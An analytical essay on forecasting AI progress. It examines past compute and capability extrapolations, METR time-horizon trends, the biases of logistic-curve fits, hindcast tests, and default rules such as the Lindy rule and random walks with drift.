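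The affordability calculations were much less useful for timing, because they give only the latest date at which a trend can end, and something else slowed this one years earlier. Epoch AI dates the slowdown to about 2018, with an 80% interval from October 2016 to August 2019, so it probably began around the time OpenAI published the trend. The largest experiment at that time cost roughly a two-thousandth of what Carey thought a private company could spend. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly with modest clusters. On this account, experiments beyond about 10²² operations needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build.

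*“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* reported that the record for compute in a single training run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. It concluded that the trend had ended almost as soon as OpenAI described it. The observation was correct, and a forecaster who tracked only the record could reasonably have called it a stall. But much of the apparent stall came from AlphaGo Zero, which used far more compute than was typical for its time because it needed most of it to simulate games. GPT-3 used only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI puts growth after 2018 at 4.2 times a year, or 3.3 times if it includes AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. Either way, the compute used by the ten largest models kept growing while the record hardly moved, and the record then rose more than sixtyfold between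 GPT-3 and GPT-4.

The newer trend has done better so far. Epoch AI showed that growth of 4–5 times a year from GPT-3 gives roughly the right figures for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, though it already knew about both models when it chose that rate. A fairer test is a hindcast, which uses only the data available at an earlier date. Growth rates fitted to models from before GPT-3 range from 3.2 to 6.9 times a year, depending on which models are included, and would have put the largest model of March 2023 between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 falls inside that range, but after less than three years the top of the range is almost nine times the bottom.

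xAI released Grok 4 after Epoch AI had published its estimate of the trend. Gemini Ultra used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, and extending the trend from there gives between 4.5 and 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is within that range. This is a clear success for plain extrapolation, though it covers only one model over nineteen months.

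In a 2025 podcast with Sevilla, Epoch AI's Edelman said she thought fivefold annual growth in training compute had probably ended already. Training runs had been getting longer each year, and she expected that to stop because developers who train for longer release their products later. She estimated that without longer runs, compute would grow 2.5 to 3 times a year. The November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still reports fivefold growth, but as an average since 2020, which could easily hide a recent slowdown. It is too early to judge Edelman's forecast, since she allowed about three years for the change to show in released models.

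### Capability after the compute slowdown

Capability growth did not obviously slow when compute growth did. METR's trend, in which time horizons double every seven months, starts in 2019, after compute growth had slowed. Forecasters who extend it today are therefore extending a trend that already reflects slower compute growth.

Part of the explanation is that developers moved their largest runs from games to language. Language models started far below the frontier, and Epoch AI estimates that their training compute grew about 9.5-fold a year from mid-2017 to May 2024. The largest ones caught up with the frontier around mid-2020, and their growth then slowed to about fivefold a year. So in its first two years, the slowdown hardly affected the models that would matter most in the 2020s.

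AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* pointed out that if people had underestimated how fast compute was growing, they had also overestimated how much progress a given amount of compute produced. This implied that slower growth in compute should hurt progress. Lohn and Musser doubted that better algorithms could make up for this, because from 2012 to 2018 algorithms had cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 25, while the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold. They expected developers to turn towards specialised systems that needed less compute. Some did, but the leading companies kept building larger general models, so this prediction has held up poorly.

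Lohn and Musser were wrong to treat the end of one growth rate as the end of scaling as a strategy. Growth by a factor of four or five a year still multiplied training compute by more than a thousand between GPT-3 and Grok 4.

### The "wall" of late 2024

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that larger models had begun to disappoint the companies building them, and Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* brought the reports together. According to The Information, OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on its predecessor by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that a forthcoming Gemini model had fallen short of Google's expectations and that Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus. *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024) quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the results of scaling up pre-training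 had plateaued. Pre-training is the phase in which a model learns patterns from vast amounts of unlabelled data.

Sutskever was talking about one method, and he said in the same interview that everyone was looking for the next one. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went further in *CONFIRMED*, taking the reports as proof that language models had reached diminishing returns, as he had been predicting since an essay of March 2022. He expected price wars and elusive profits, and thought the financial bubble might burst quickly once investors understood this. The following February, he was still arguing in Fortune (2025) that pure scaling was running out.

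Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that "There is no wall". Dario Amodei of Anthropic admitted that only induction supported the belief that the next two years would resemble the last ten, but said he had seen enough earlier doubts prove wrong to expect scaling to continue. Both men had commercial reasons to say so, and Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars at the time.

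OpenAI had already made the next method public that September, when it released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which both news articles discuss. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, had seen in poker how much extra computation at the time of answering could help. Giving a program 20 seconds of computation on a hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

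The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 14 points a year since then, compared with only 6 for models that don't reason. Sutskever may well have been right about pre-training, but a forecaster who believed him and extrapolated only from non-reasoning models would have missed more than half of the gain.

The evidence against Marcus is narrower than it looks from these numbers. Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of its four measures, WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other three draw heavily on programming and mathematics, which developers can easily train models on because a computer can check the answers. Progress in those subjects doesn't show whether models still invent facts, which was a large part of his argument. His financial prediction had no date, so nobody can show that it was wrong. But if the "wall" is read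 as a forecast that capability in general would stop improving, it failed within months.

### Forecasts with numbers

METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, when the best model had a time horizon of about an hour. At that pace, the horizon would have reached about 3.3 hours a year later. Eleven months after publication, Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours), and even the low end of that interval is above the extrapolation. People who used METR's headline figure and ignored its caveat about a possible acceleration made forecasts that were too low by a factor of three or four after one year.

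Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made a similar mistake even though she allowed for faster progress. On 14 January 2026 she predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours. She suspected that progress had sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The following month, in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she called the forecast much too conservative, as Opus 4.6's measured time horizon was already halfway to her median.

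She considered the 12-hour figure noisy, so she didn't rely on it alone. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, at least some of the time, and it solved four reliably. She now guessed that the figure would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026, if it could still be measured.

After Opus 4.6, her original median of 24 hours would have required a marked slowdown, to only one doubling in almost eleven months. But her revised figure requires a doubling about every three and a half months, which is faster than the four-month pace that recent measurements support. A forecaster whose first estimate was too low may well overcorrect, so the revised figure could turn out too high.

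*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, erred in the other direction by predicting progress that was too fast. It described how AI might go from unreliable assistants to superhuman systems by the end of 2027. When the group graded its early predictions, it found that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and it later put the figure at "more like 75%". At 65%, an event that the scenario places two years after publication would arrive after 37 months, and at 75% after 32. These figures warrant some caution because the group graded its own work, although it did report a miss.

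Expert panels have been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from AI specialists and from people with strong forecasting records, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Because developers work hardest on abilities that benchmarks can measure, this is weaker evidence that the same experts underestimate AI's effect on the economy.

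### High over five years, low over one

| Forecast | Quantity | Time until checked | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman, 2018 | Training compute | 5 years | Far too high |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Training compute | About 1 year | Roughly right |
| "Wall" claims, 2024 | Capability | Months | Too low |
| METR's seven-month trend, 2025 | Time horizon | 1 year | Too low by a factor of 3–4 |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Several measures | About 1 year | Too high, at 65–75% of predicted pace |
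| Expert panel | Benchmarks | Up to a few years | Too low |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Time horizon | Weeks | Too low, by her own account |

Simple extrapolation greatly overestimated compute over five years and underestimated capability over one. The long forecast and most of the short ones in the table concern different quantities, so the table can't show whether trends hold up better over short periods than long ones. Over nearly the same months, progress has so far been slower than in *AI 2027*, which assumed a large acceleration, and faster than METR's trend, which assumed none.

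The table also has fewer independent cases than rows. The capability forecasts were all too low or too high about the same few years, when reasoning models arrived and developers spent heavily on training them. Anyone who didn't foresee that was likely to be wrong about benchmarks, time horizons and the "wall" together. The compute forecasts mostly concern a single bend in the trend around 2018. That leaves perhaps two independent events, one slowdown and one acceleration, which is far too few to tell how often AI trends bend or in which direction.

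No extrapolation of time horizons is old enough to check over five years, the period in which the compute trend broke down. METR's will be five years old in March 2030.

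## Testing whether the data already show a bend

Past forecasts include few examples of AI trends bending, but a forecaster can look for a bend in current data. The usual test is to fit an exponential and a logistic curve to the same points and see which fits better. This test works badly before the trend reaches its inflection point, because the two curves nearly coincide until then.

### How far apart the curves are

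Early on, the logistic curve is almost equal to the exponential K × e^(r(t − t₀)). Dividing that exponential by the logistic gives the gap between them:

exponential / logistic = 1 / (1 − y/K)

As before, y is the curve's value and K is its ceiling. The table applies this to a quantity that starts out doubling every four months.

| Share of ceiling reached | Time | Exponential too high by |
|---|---|---|
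| 1% | 27 months before inflection | 1% |
| 10% | 13 months before | 11% |
| 25% | 6 months before | 33% |
| 50% | At inflection | A factor of 2 |
| 75% | 6 months after | A factor of 4 |
| 90% | 13 months after | A factor of 10 |

In practice the gap is even smaller, because nobody knows the true early growth rate, and a slightly slower exponential fits the start of the bend quite well.

METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) puts the error bars on time horizons at a factor of about two in each direction, and wider for recent models such as Claude Opus 4.5. The curves don't differ by that much until the inflection point. If the models' errors were independent, combining four models would reduce the error from a factor of 2 to about 1.4, a gap the curves reach about five months before the inflection. But METR tests all the models on the same tasks, so they can share errors. An error that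 shifts every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the test for a bend, but an error in the longest tasks shifts all the newest models together and looks just like a bend.

So a bend of this kind is nearly impossible to detect in advance but fairly easy to detect six months to a year later, if the test can still measure the models by then.

### Fitted ceilings tend to be too low

A forecaster who fits a logistic curve anyway will get an estimate of the ceiling. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994) measured the error in such estimates by fitting about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data. If the data covered at least half of the curve and each point was accurate to within 10%, the fitted ceiling was within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence. Time horizons are much noisier, and the dispute is over whether they cover half of the curve.

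Fitted S-curves also tend to flatten too early and too low. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, writes that every fitting program produces curves that flatten about as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that noisy data make this worse. He compensates by fitting the same data several times with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling. Even so, ten years later his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low.

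Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, studied the same bias in the Bass model, which marketers use to forecast the spread of new products. In that model, the number of new adopters per period is

(p + q × N/m) × (m − N)

where N is the number of people who have already adopted, m is the ceiling, p is the rate at which people adopt on their own, and q is the strength of imitation. With p at zero, this is a logistic curve. Studies that used the model often put the ceiling close to the last observed total. When Van den Bulte and Lilien added later data for twelve innovations, each 10% rise in observed adoption raised the fitted ceiling by about 5%. If that held over a full doubling, the ceiling would rise by 43%. A forecaster who refits the curve every year will therefore tend to find that the ceiling has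 moved up, much as the IEA's flat line for solar did.

This drift can occur even when the fitted curve is the right one. Van den Bulte and Lilien found it in data simulated from the Bass model itself, where under realistic conditions the fitted ceiling could be 20% too low and the estimated strength of imitation 30% too high. The data contain too little information to determine three parameters at once, since a fast curve with a low ceiling and a slower one with a high ceiling can pass through nearly the same points. Adding parameters to make the model more flexible increased the drift for six innovations.

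An error of 20% would hardly matter for time horizons, where it amounts to a third of a doubling. With noisier data from earlier in the curve, the error can be far larger. *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information* fitted a generalised logistic curve to early American case counts and estimated a final total of about 1.76 million. The United States later recorded more than 100 million cases. The researchers had warned that early predictions of an epidemic are "often futile and misleading", and a single S-curve could not represent the later waves, which came with new variants and changes in behaviour.

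### An inflection point dated to June 2025

METR also fitted logistic curves in its original study and found inflection points far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) dispute this in *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, which circulated from February 2026 and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML. The paper is the most explicit claim so far that METR's data already show a bend. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons by minimizing squared error and dated the inflection point to 6 June 2025. The mean squared error was 27 for their curve and 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

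In June 2025, the longest time horizon METR had measured was o3's, at 92 minutes according to a comment in *tdko's Shortform*. An S-curve with its inflection point near that value would flatten at about three hours, because the inflection point is halfway to the ceiling.

The comparison of errors is weaker evidence of a bend than it looks. The exponential is a limiting case of the logistic, with a ceiling so high that it has no effect. A logistic fitted to the same data by the same rule can therefore never fit worse, whether or not the trend is bending. The fitting rules also differed in this case. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, not to minimize the error in minutes that the comparison uses.

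Measuring errors in minutes also gives a few recent models nearly all the influence over the fitted curve. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes and GPT-5's is 137. A curve that predicts double GPT-4's horizon is off by 4 minutes, which adds 16 to the sum of squares. A 3% error on GPT-5 adds slightly more, and a 20% error adds about 750. On a log scale, the same percentage error adds the same amount for every model, so all six years of data help determine the curve.

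A fit in raw minutes depends mostly on models from 2025. The comment in *tdko's Shortform* lists six of them, all released within about six months, with horizons between 68 and 137 minutes. These horizons were also among the least certain measurements. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) counted only 14 tasks in METR's data that take people between one and four hours. With so few models and tasks, and error bars of a factor of two, horizons can easily seem to level off.

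### Two S-curves multiplied together

Ge, Bastani and Bastani also propose a model with a reason for the bend. They split capability into a base part, which comes from making models larger and training them on more data, and a reasoning part, which comes from newer training methods. Each part follows its own S-curve, and the two multiply:

capability = base × reasoning

Because capability is the product of the base and reasoning parts, its percentage growth rate is the sum of theirs. Capability grows quickly while both parts are far below their ceilings. When the base part flattens, only reasoning still contributes, and once that flattens too, growth ends. If base were at 90% of its ceiling and reasoning at 50%, for example, capability could rise by a factor of at most 1 / (0.9 × 0.5), or about 2.2.

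Ge, Bastani and Bastani also prove a result for a longer chain of evenly spaced S-curves. The growth rate is roughly proportional to the number of factors that have not yet flattened, so it falls in steps. The mathematics is sound, but its implications for AI depend on how many factors there are. A forecaster using the same model in early 2024, before anyone had released a reasoning model, would have included only one factor and predicted a ceiling that the second factor, reasoning, then raised. The three researchers acknowledge that one could split capability further, into data, architectures and several stages of training, but say that too little information about the leading models is public to do so.

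They also acknowledge that they tested all their curves on the same data used to fit them, and that their models have more parameters than METR's. They call the comparison of squared errors unfair, and they consider multiplying the two parts plausible but in need of much more validation. Their stated aim was to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile and that a plateau, or perhaps linear growth, is a highly plausible alternative. A reader who sees only the title could easily think they claim more than that.

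### The models released afterwards

This AI forecast is at the top of the "Hall Of Fame" in Astral Codex Ten, where Scott Alexander reproduces a chart in which the next model after the analysis lands well off the predicted curve. He argues that every exponential must bend at some time, but that this gives no reason to expect the bend just when someone is analysing the data. He says anyone who predicts a bend soon should either model what drives the trend or accept the Lindy rule, by which a trend of unknown cause lasts about as long again as it already has.

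Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the paper, and even the low end of its 95% interval, 5.3 hours, is well above a three-hour ceiling. That is enough to rule out a curve that had passed its inflection point in mid-2025 and was flattening at a few hours. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* places the model slightly above METR's trend line at 50% success, well within the margin of error, so the result did not show that progress had sped up.

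The product model has not been tested as clearly. Its projection stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026, so the results of an AI model released in February could not show which was right. By then the best models were too capable for METR's older suite to measure. The fast progress in its November update is evidence against an early plateau, but weaker evidence against one in 2027 or 2028.

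### Four shapes that fit the same past

There is better support for the narrower claim that the data are not enough to tell which curve is right. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed the individual task results instead of fitting a curve to the time horizons calculated from them. Like the ECI, his analysis uses item response theory, which estimates the ability of the AI models and the difficulty of the tasks together. In his analysis, a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes people, plus a random part for tasks that are unusually easy or hard for their length.

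The random variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length was large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for an AI model as a typical task 4.7 times as long. METR's own fit treats all tasks of the same length as equally difficult.

Moss then let ability follow four different paths over time. The linear path is ordinary exponential growth in the horizon, while the quadratic accelerates. The power law can bend either way, and the saturating path levels off at a ceiling. All four fitted equally well, with the same average squared error in predicted chances of success (0.067) and nearly the same scores on a standard estimate of how well each would predict observations left out of the fit. They disagree a great deal about when a model will complete half of the tasks that take a person one month, or 125 years. (Some forecasters use the longer figure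 as a threshold for fully automated coding.)

| Path | One-month horizon | 95% interval | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 | June 2030 |
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 | July 2032 |
| Saturating | Almost never | | Almost never |

On the linear path, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months. Going from one month to 125 years is a 1,500-fold increase, or 10.6 doublings, so it takes close to four years. The same increase takes about two years on the quadratic path.

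Each interval assumes that its own path is correct. The linear interval begins in March 2028, four months after the quadratic path's central date, so fitting only the straight line would give a range that excludes a forecast that the data support equally well. None of the intervals allows for the chance that the threshold is never reached. Moss adds that they are all too narrow because he treated the human completion times as exact.

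The "almost never" in the last row must depend partly on the prior, the assumptions that a Bayesian analysis starts with, because the data contain very little information about where a distant ceiling would be. Moss let AI coding tools choose his priors and did not test how much the results depend on them. When he tried a path that shoots up to infinity on a particular date, the data did not move the estimated date away from the prior at all. The saturating path may have a similar problem, or the usual bias towards a low ceiling. Its fit shows that a plateau is consistent with the data, but is poor evidence that the plateau would come before one-month tasks.

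The power law could have bent downwards, but the data favoured a slight upward bend, which is slight evidence against a gradual slowdown. A METR researcher who replied to Moss guessed that the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would best fit the full record from 2019. Moss then added the older data and refitted all the models. Their scores remained very close, but the longer record had a kink that no single smooth curve fitted well.

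The clearest bend in METR's record is upward. In a later comment, Korenblit, a data science student, allowed for errors in the human times and fitted two straight lines with a break between them. The break fell in early 2024, and the line after it was almost eight times as steep. This version received 64% of the weight when he combined it with a single line, though he called the result "a lean, not a clear win". *METR time horizons now 10x/year* reports a similar change, with horizons growing about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold since. It also forecasts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets.

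### Epoch AI's test on later data

A curve with enough parameters can fit any past data, so a hindcast is a better test. Epoch AI ran a series of hindcasts in April 2026, using expanding-window cross-validation. For time horizons, it fitted each candidate curve to models released up to January 2024 and predicted the time horizons of all later models. It then added the next model to the fit, predicted the rest again, and repeated this until the end of the data. The main score was the typical error for models released within six months after each cutoff.

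The four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics tests and another built from WeirdML. Epoch AI reported acceleration on the first three because a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted them best. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test doesn't establish the rate of acceleration. A single straight line predicted WeirdML best, but only about a year of that data predates reasoning models, which would make a change of pace hard to detect.

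How often companies release models can distort such a test. If a company splits one large improvement into four small releases, a chart with one point per release may seem to show faster progress. Epoch AI therefore ran the analysis both with one value per model and with daily values, and the main conclusions held. It also removed one observation at a time (or a tenth of the daily data) and kept any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. It calls this an approximate guide to which curves are close to the best, and the guide is sensible when a single model can change the ranking.

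The test is limited as a check for stalls because none of the eight candidates had a ceiling, and Epoch AI constrained the quadratic so that it couldn't bend downwards. The candidates were a straight line, the pair of lines for the two kinds of model, a line that could change slope once, and five accelerating curves. The pair of lines and the line with a change of slope could have turned down, so the result is some evidence against a marked slowdown before April 2026. But the test doesn't compare continued growth with growth towards a ceiling.

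The other weakness is hindsight. The winning curve separates reasoning models from the rest, a distinction nobody would have thought of in January 2024, before the first reasoning model existed. Epoch AI held back the later data, but it already knew about reasoning models when it ran the test. A forecaster today may likewise lack the category that will best describe the next two years.

### Bends that come from the yardstick

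A real bend in the measurements may come mostly from the choice of scale rather than from AI. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) treats the straight line of the ECI and the steep curve of time horizons as the same trend on two scales. Whether a curve has an inflection point also depends on the scale. If time horizons in hours follow a logistic curve, that curve has an inflection point at half its ceiling, but its logarithm has none, because the logarithm's slope falls from the start. A claim that AI has passed its inflection point therefore means little unless it specifies the scale.

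Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time people need to do it. Difficulty rises fairly steadily except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises at all. On METR's scale, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A series of models that improved at an even pace would pass through the flat range quickly and then seem to slow down.

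This has probably not distorted METR's chart much so far. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to human time, and after rescaling, the results almost matched METR's published horizons. They don't dispute the exponential trend, but they are concerned that the relation between human time and difficulty could become flatter or steeper for longer tasks. Suppose that ability rises by one unit every four months and that doubling a task's length adds one unit of difficulty. The horizon then doubles every four months. If each doubling beyond 30 hours added two units instead, the horizon would take eight months to double from that point on, even though the models kept improving at the same pace.

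Changes in METR's methods can have a similar effect. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), one possible correction would cut the 50% horizons of the leading models by about 30%, though the cut could be anywhere from zero to 60%. At four months per doubling, a 30% cut equals about two months of progress, and a 60% cut equals more than five. Applying the correction only to the newest models would make progress appear to slow. METR also corrected an error in its fitting code on 3 March 2026. When it moved to a new task suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had older estimates (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). A forecaster who combines figures from different versions may find a bend at the date the method changed.

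### A procedure, with a worked example

The first step is to collect values from a single version of the measure and take their logarithms, so that a 20% error counts the same for old and new models. A score needs a different treatment if it is capped at 100%.

Next, the forecaster chooses the candidate curves, including at least one that accelerates, one straight line, one line with a break and one that saturates. Modis advises using a logistic only where something multiplies and competes for a limited resource, or where the data already cover much of an S-curve. Neither condition obviously holds for time horizons, which is a reason to give little credence to a saturating curve's estimated ceiling. But leaving out the saturating curve would rule out a stall by assumption.

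The forecaster then holds back the most recent data and fits the curves to the rest. Suppose it is August 2025, and the data run from GPT-4 (4 minutes, March 2023) to GPT-5 (137 minutes). A straight line between those two models on a log scale has a doubling time of 5.7 months. Someone who thinks progress sped up in 2024 might use four months instead. The table compares the forecasts from these two doubling times and from two saturating curves with Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours (interval 5.3 to 66) in February 2026.

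| Curve from August 2025 | Forecast for February 2026 | Inside the interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 5.7 months | 4.7 hours | No, just below |
| Exponential, doubling every 4 months | 6.5 hours | Yes |
| Logistic, 4 months at first, ceiling of 50 hours | 6.0 hours | Yes |
| Logistic, ceiling of 3 hours | Under 3 hours | No |

All four forecasts were below the measured value. The lowest ceiling fails the test by a wide margin, but the slower exponential fails so narrowly that one more model could change the result. The test can't distinguish a 50-hour ceiling from no ceiling because the two curves differ by half an hour in February 2026 and don't approach a twofold difference until early 2027.

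One model is too few for a real test, so the forecaster should repeat the test from several cutoffs, as Epoch AI did. If the fitted ceiling rises each time new data come in, it is probably just following the latest data point. If recent models all fall on the same side of a curve, the curve has the wrong shape even if its average error is small. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* found that the latest eight models fell below an exponential fitted to scores on GPQA Diamond, a science test. If each model were equally likely to fall above or below the curve, all eight would fall below it by chance about once in 256 times. The cause may well be the test's maximum score, since the best models were already above 90%.

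The last step is to report every curve the data have not ruled out, each with its own forecast. From August 2025, the four-month exponential reaches 100 hours around June 2027, while the curve with a 50-hour ceiling never does. The forecaster should publish both forecasts rather than an average, which would describe neither future, and state how much weight each receives. Those weights have to be based on something other than how well the curves fit the data.

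## Setting a default when the cause of the trend is unknown

When several curves fit the data equally well, a forecaster still has to decide how likely the trend is to stop. A model of the causes would be the best guide, but such models are incomplete for AI capability because nobody knows how long researchers will keep finding new methods, even though data centres can be counted. The forecaster needs a default for what the model leaves out, and it can't depend on a theory of the cause. Three candidates are the Lindy rule, a random walk with drift and the damped trend, which give very different answers.

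### The Lindy rule

Under the Lindy rule, a trend lasts about as long again as it already has. The usual justification comes from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's paper *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Nature, 1993). If nothing is special about the moment when someone observes a phenomenon, that moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the phenomenon's life.

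Suppose a trend is T years old and will last L years in total. The share of its life that is already over, T/L, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next t years if L is less than T + t, which is the same as T/L being more than T/(T + t). So

P(ends within t years) = 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

When t equals T, the probability is one half, so the median remaining life equals the present age. Gott prefers a 95% range, from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it.

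In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander applies the rule to AI. He dates the "scaling era" from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old, and gets a 22% chance (2/9) that it ends within two years. Gott's 95% range for how much longer the trend will last is about two months to 273 years.

The 22% depends heavily on the start date, which Alexander admits is somewhat arbitrary.

| Trend dated from | Age in 2026 | Ends within 2 years | Ends within 5 years |
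|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 years | 12.5% | 26% |
| "Scaling era", 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 42% |
| Faster progress since early 2024 | 2.5 years | 44% | 67% |

The forecast also depends on whether "about as long again" refers to the median or the mean. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) shows that if the mean remaining life is proportional to age, lifetimes must follow a power law, in which very long lives are rare but not negligible. Under that law, a seven-year-old trend with a mean remaining life of seven years has a 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, chance of ending within two years. Gott's formula gives 22% because it sets the median at seven years. Its mean is infinite because a few trends last extremely long.

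### What the rule takes for granted

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that Gott's derivation works only for an observer who doesn't know the phenomenon's age. Once the age T is known, the chance of lasting another t years is the share of similar things reaching age T that also reach T + t. Gott's formula gives that share correctly only if trends have no typical lifetime, so that half of those that reach one year also reach two, half of those that reach two also reach four, and so on at every age.

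Dogs have a typical lifetime. In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs owned by people in his department and picked the six that were over ten years old. For each one, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog would not live to twice its age, at two to one in Gott's favour. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living that long, so Gott should have expected to win $3,000 overall. He declined, and Caves confirmed in 2008 that Gott would have lost all six bets.

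In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) replies that the rule applies to a random dog, and that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition. He also reports a test on the 313 world leaders in power the day his original article appeared. By July 2003, his 95% range had been right for 295 and wrong for 17, with one undecided. Caves accepts that the rule works for samples chosen without regard to age, but considers this trivial, since about half of any such sample will be in the first half of their lives. The test is also easy to pass because the top of the range is about 1,500 times the bottom.

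Gott agrees that records of similar cases can give better predictions than the rule. When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, the rule gave him between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. Using the terms of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295 days. Using the two-term limit and past rates of re-election and death narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796. Clinton served 2,795 more days.

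There are hardly any records of how long AI trends last. The compute trend that OpenAI described lasted about six years, from 2012 to 2018. The first trend in METR's time horizons lasted about five years, from 2019 until early 2024, when progress seems to have sped up. Both were shorter than the seven years the current trend has supposedly lasted already, but two cases are far too few to show how long such trends typically last.

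The rule's assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful. Gott says he would not use the rule at a wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin. Similarly, people often ask how long a trend will last just after someone has noticed it, or when there are signs of trouble. In 2018, when OpenAI's compute trend was probably already ending, the rule would have given it an even chance of lasting until about 2024.

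A more basic objection is that a trend is a line fitted to data, not an object with a lifetime. It ends when another line fits better, and the new line may be steeper. Alexander's rule concerns the time until a trend "changes shape", and the clearest change in METR's record was an acceleration. His 22% is therefore the probability of any change in the trend within two years, not just a stall. If half of such changes were slowdowns and a quarter of those were complete stalls, the chance of a stall in that period would be a little under 3%. Both shares are made up, but a forecaster who quotes 22% as the chance of a stall is in effect assuming that every change is a slowdown and every slowdown is a complete stall.

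The rule is also wrong for trends that use up something limited. Each year of growth makes such a trend less likely to continue for another year, while the rule implies that it becomes more likely to. If developers triple their spending every year and can afford at most nine times what they spend now, the trend has two years left, regardless of how long it has already lasted.

### A random walk with drift

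Gott's rule says nothing about how far a quantity might stray from its trend before the trend ends. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimated this from the cost records of many technologies. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant drift, μ, plus a random shock:

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + shock

A forecaster who fits a straight line expects the cost to return to the line after an unusual year. In a random walk, the shock from that year is permanent, so the forecast starts from the latest value. The estimated drift is the average past yearly change, or the total change divided by the number of years, so only the first and last values affect it.

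If s is the typical size of a yearly shock and the forecaster has m past changes, the expected squared error after h years is roughly

s² × (h + h²/m)

The h term comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The h²/m term comes from the error in the estimated drift, which the forecaster repeats every year. With five past changes, the bracket is 1.2 after one year, 10 after five years and 30 after ten, so the typical error after ten years is five times the error after one. (A further factor, which is large when m is small, allows for having to estimate s from the same few years.)

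Farmer and Lafond tested this with hindcasts for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, many chemicals and Japanese beer. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to twenty years ahead, each using only the latest six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the formula underestimated their size until Farmer and Lafond allowed shocks in neighbouring years to be correlated, so that a bad year tends to follow a bad year.

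They concluded that trends sometimes break, but not so often or so badly that forecasting becomes useless. They found no significant bias in either direction in forecasts up to eleven years ahead. At longer horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although fewer technologies had records long enough to test this.

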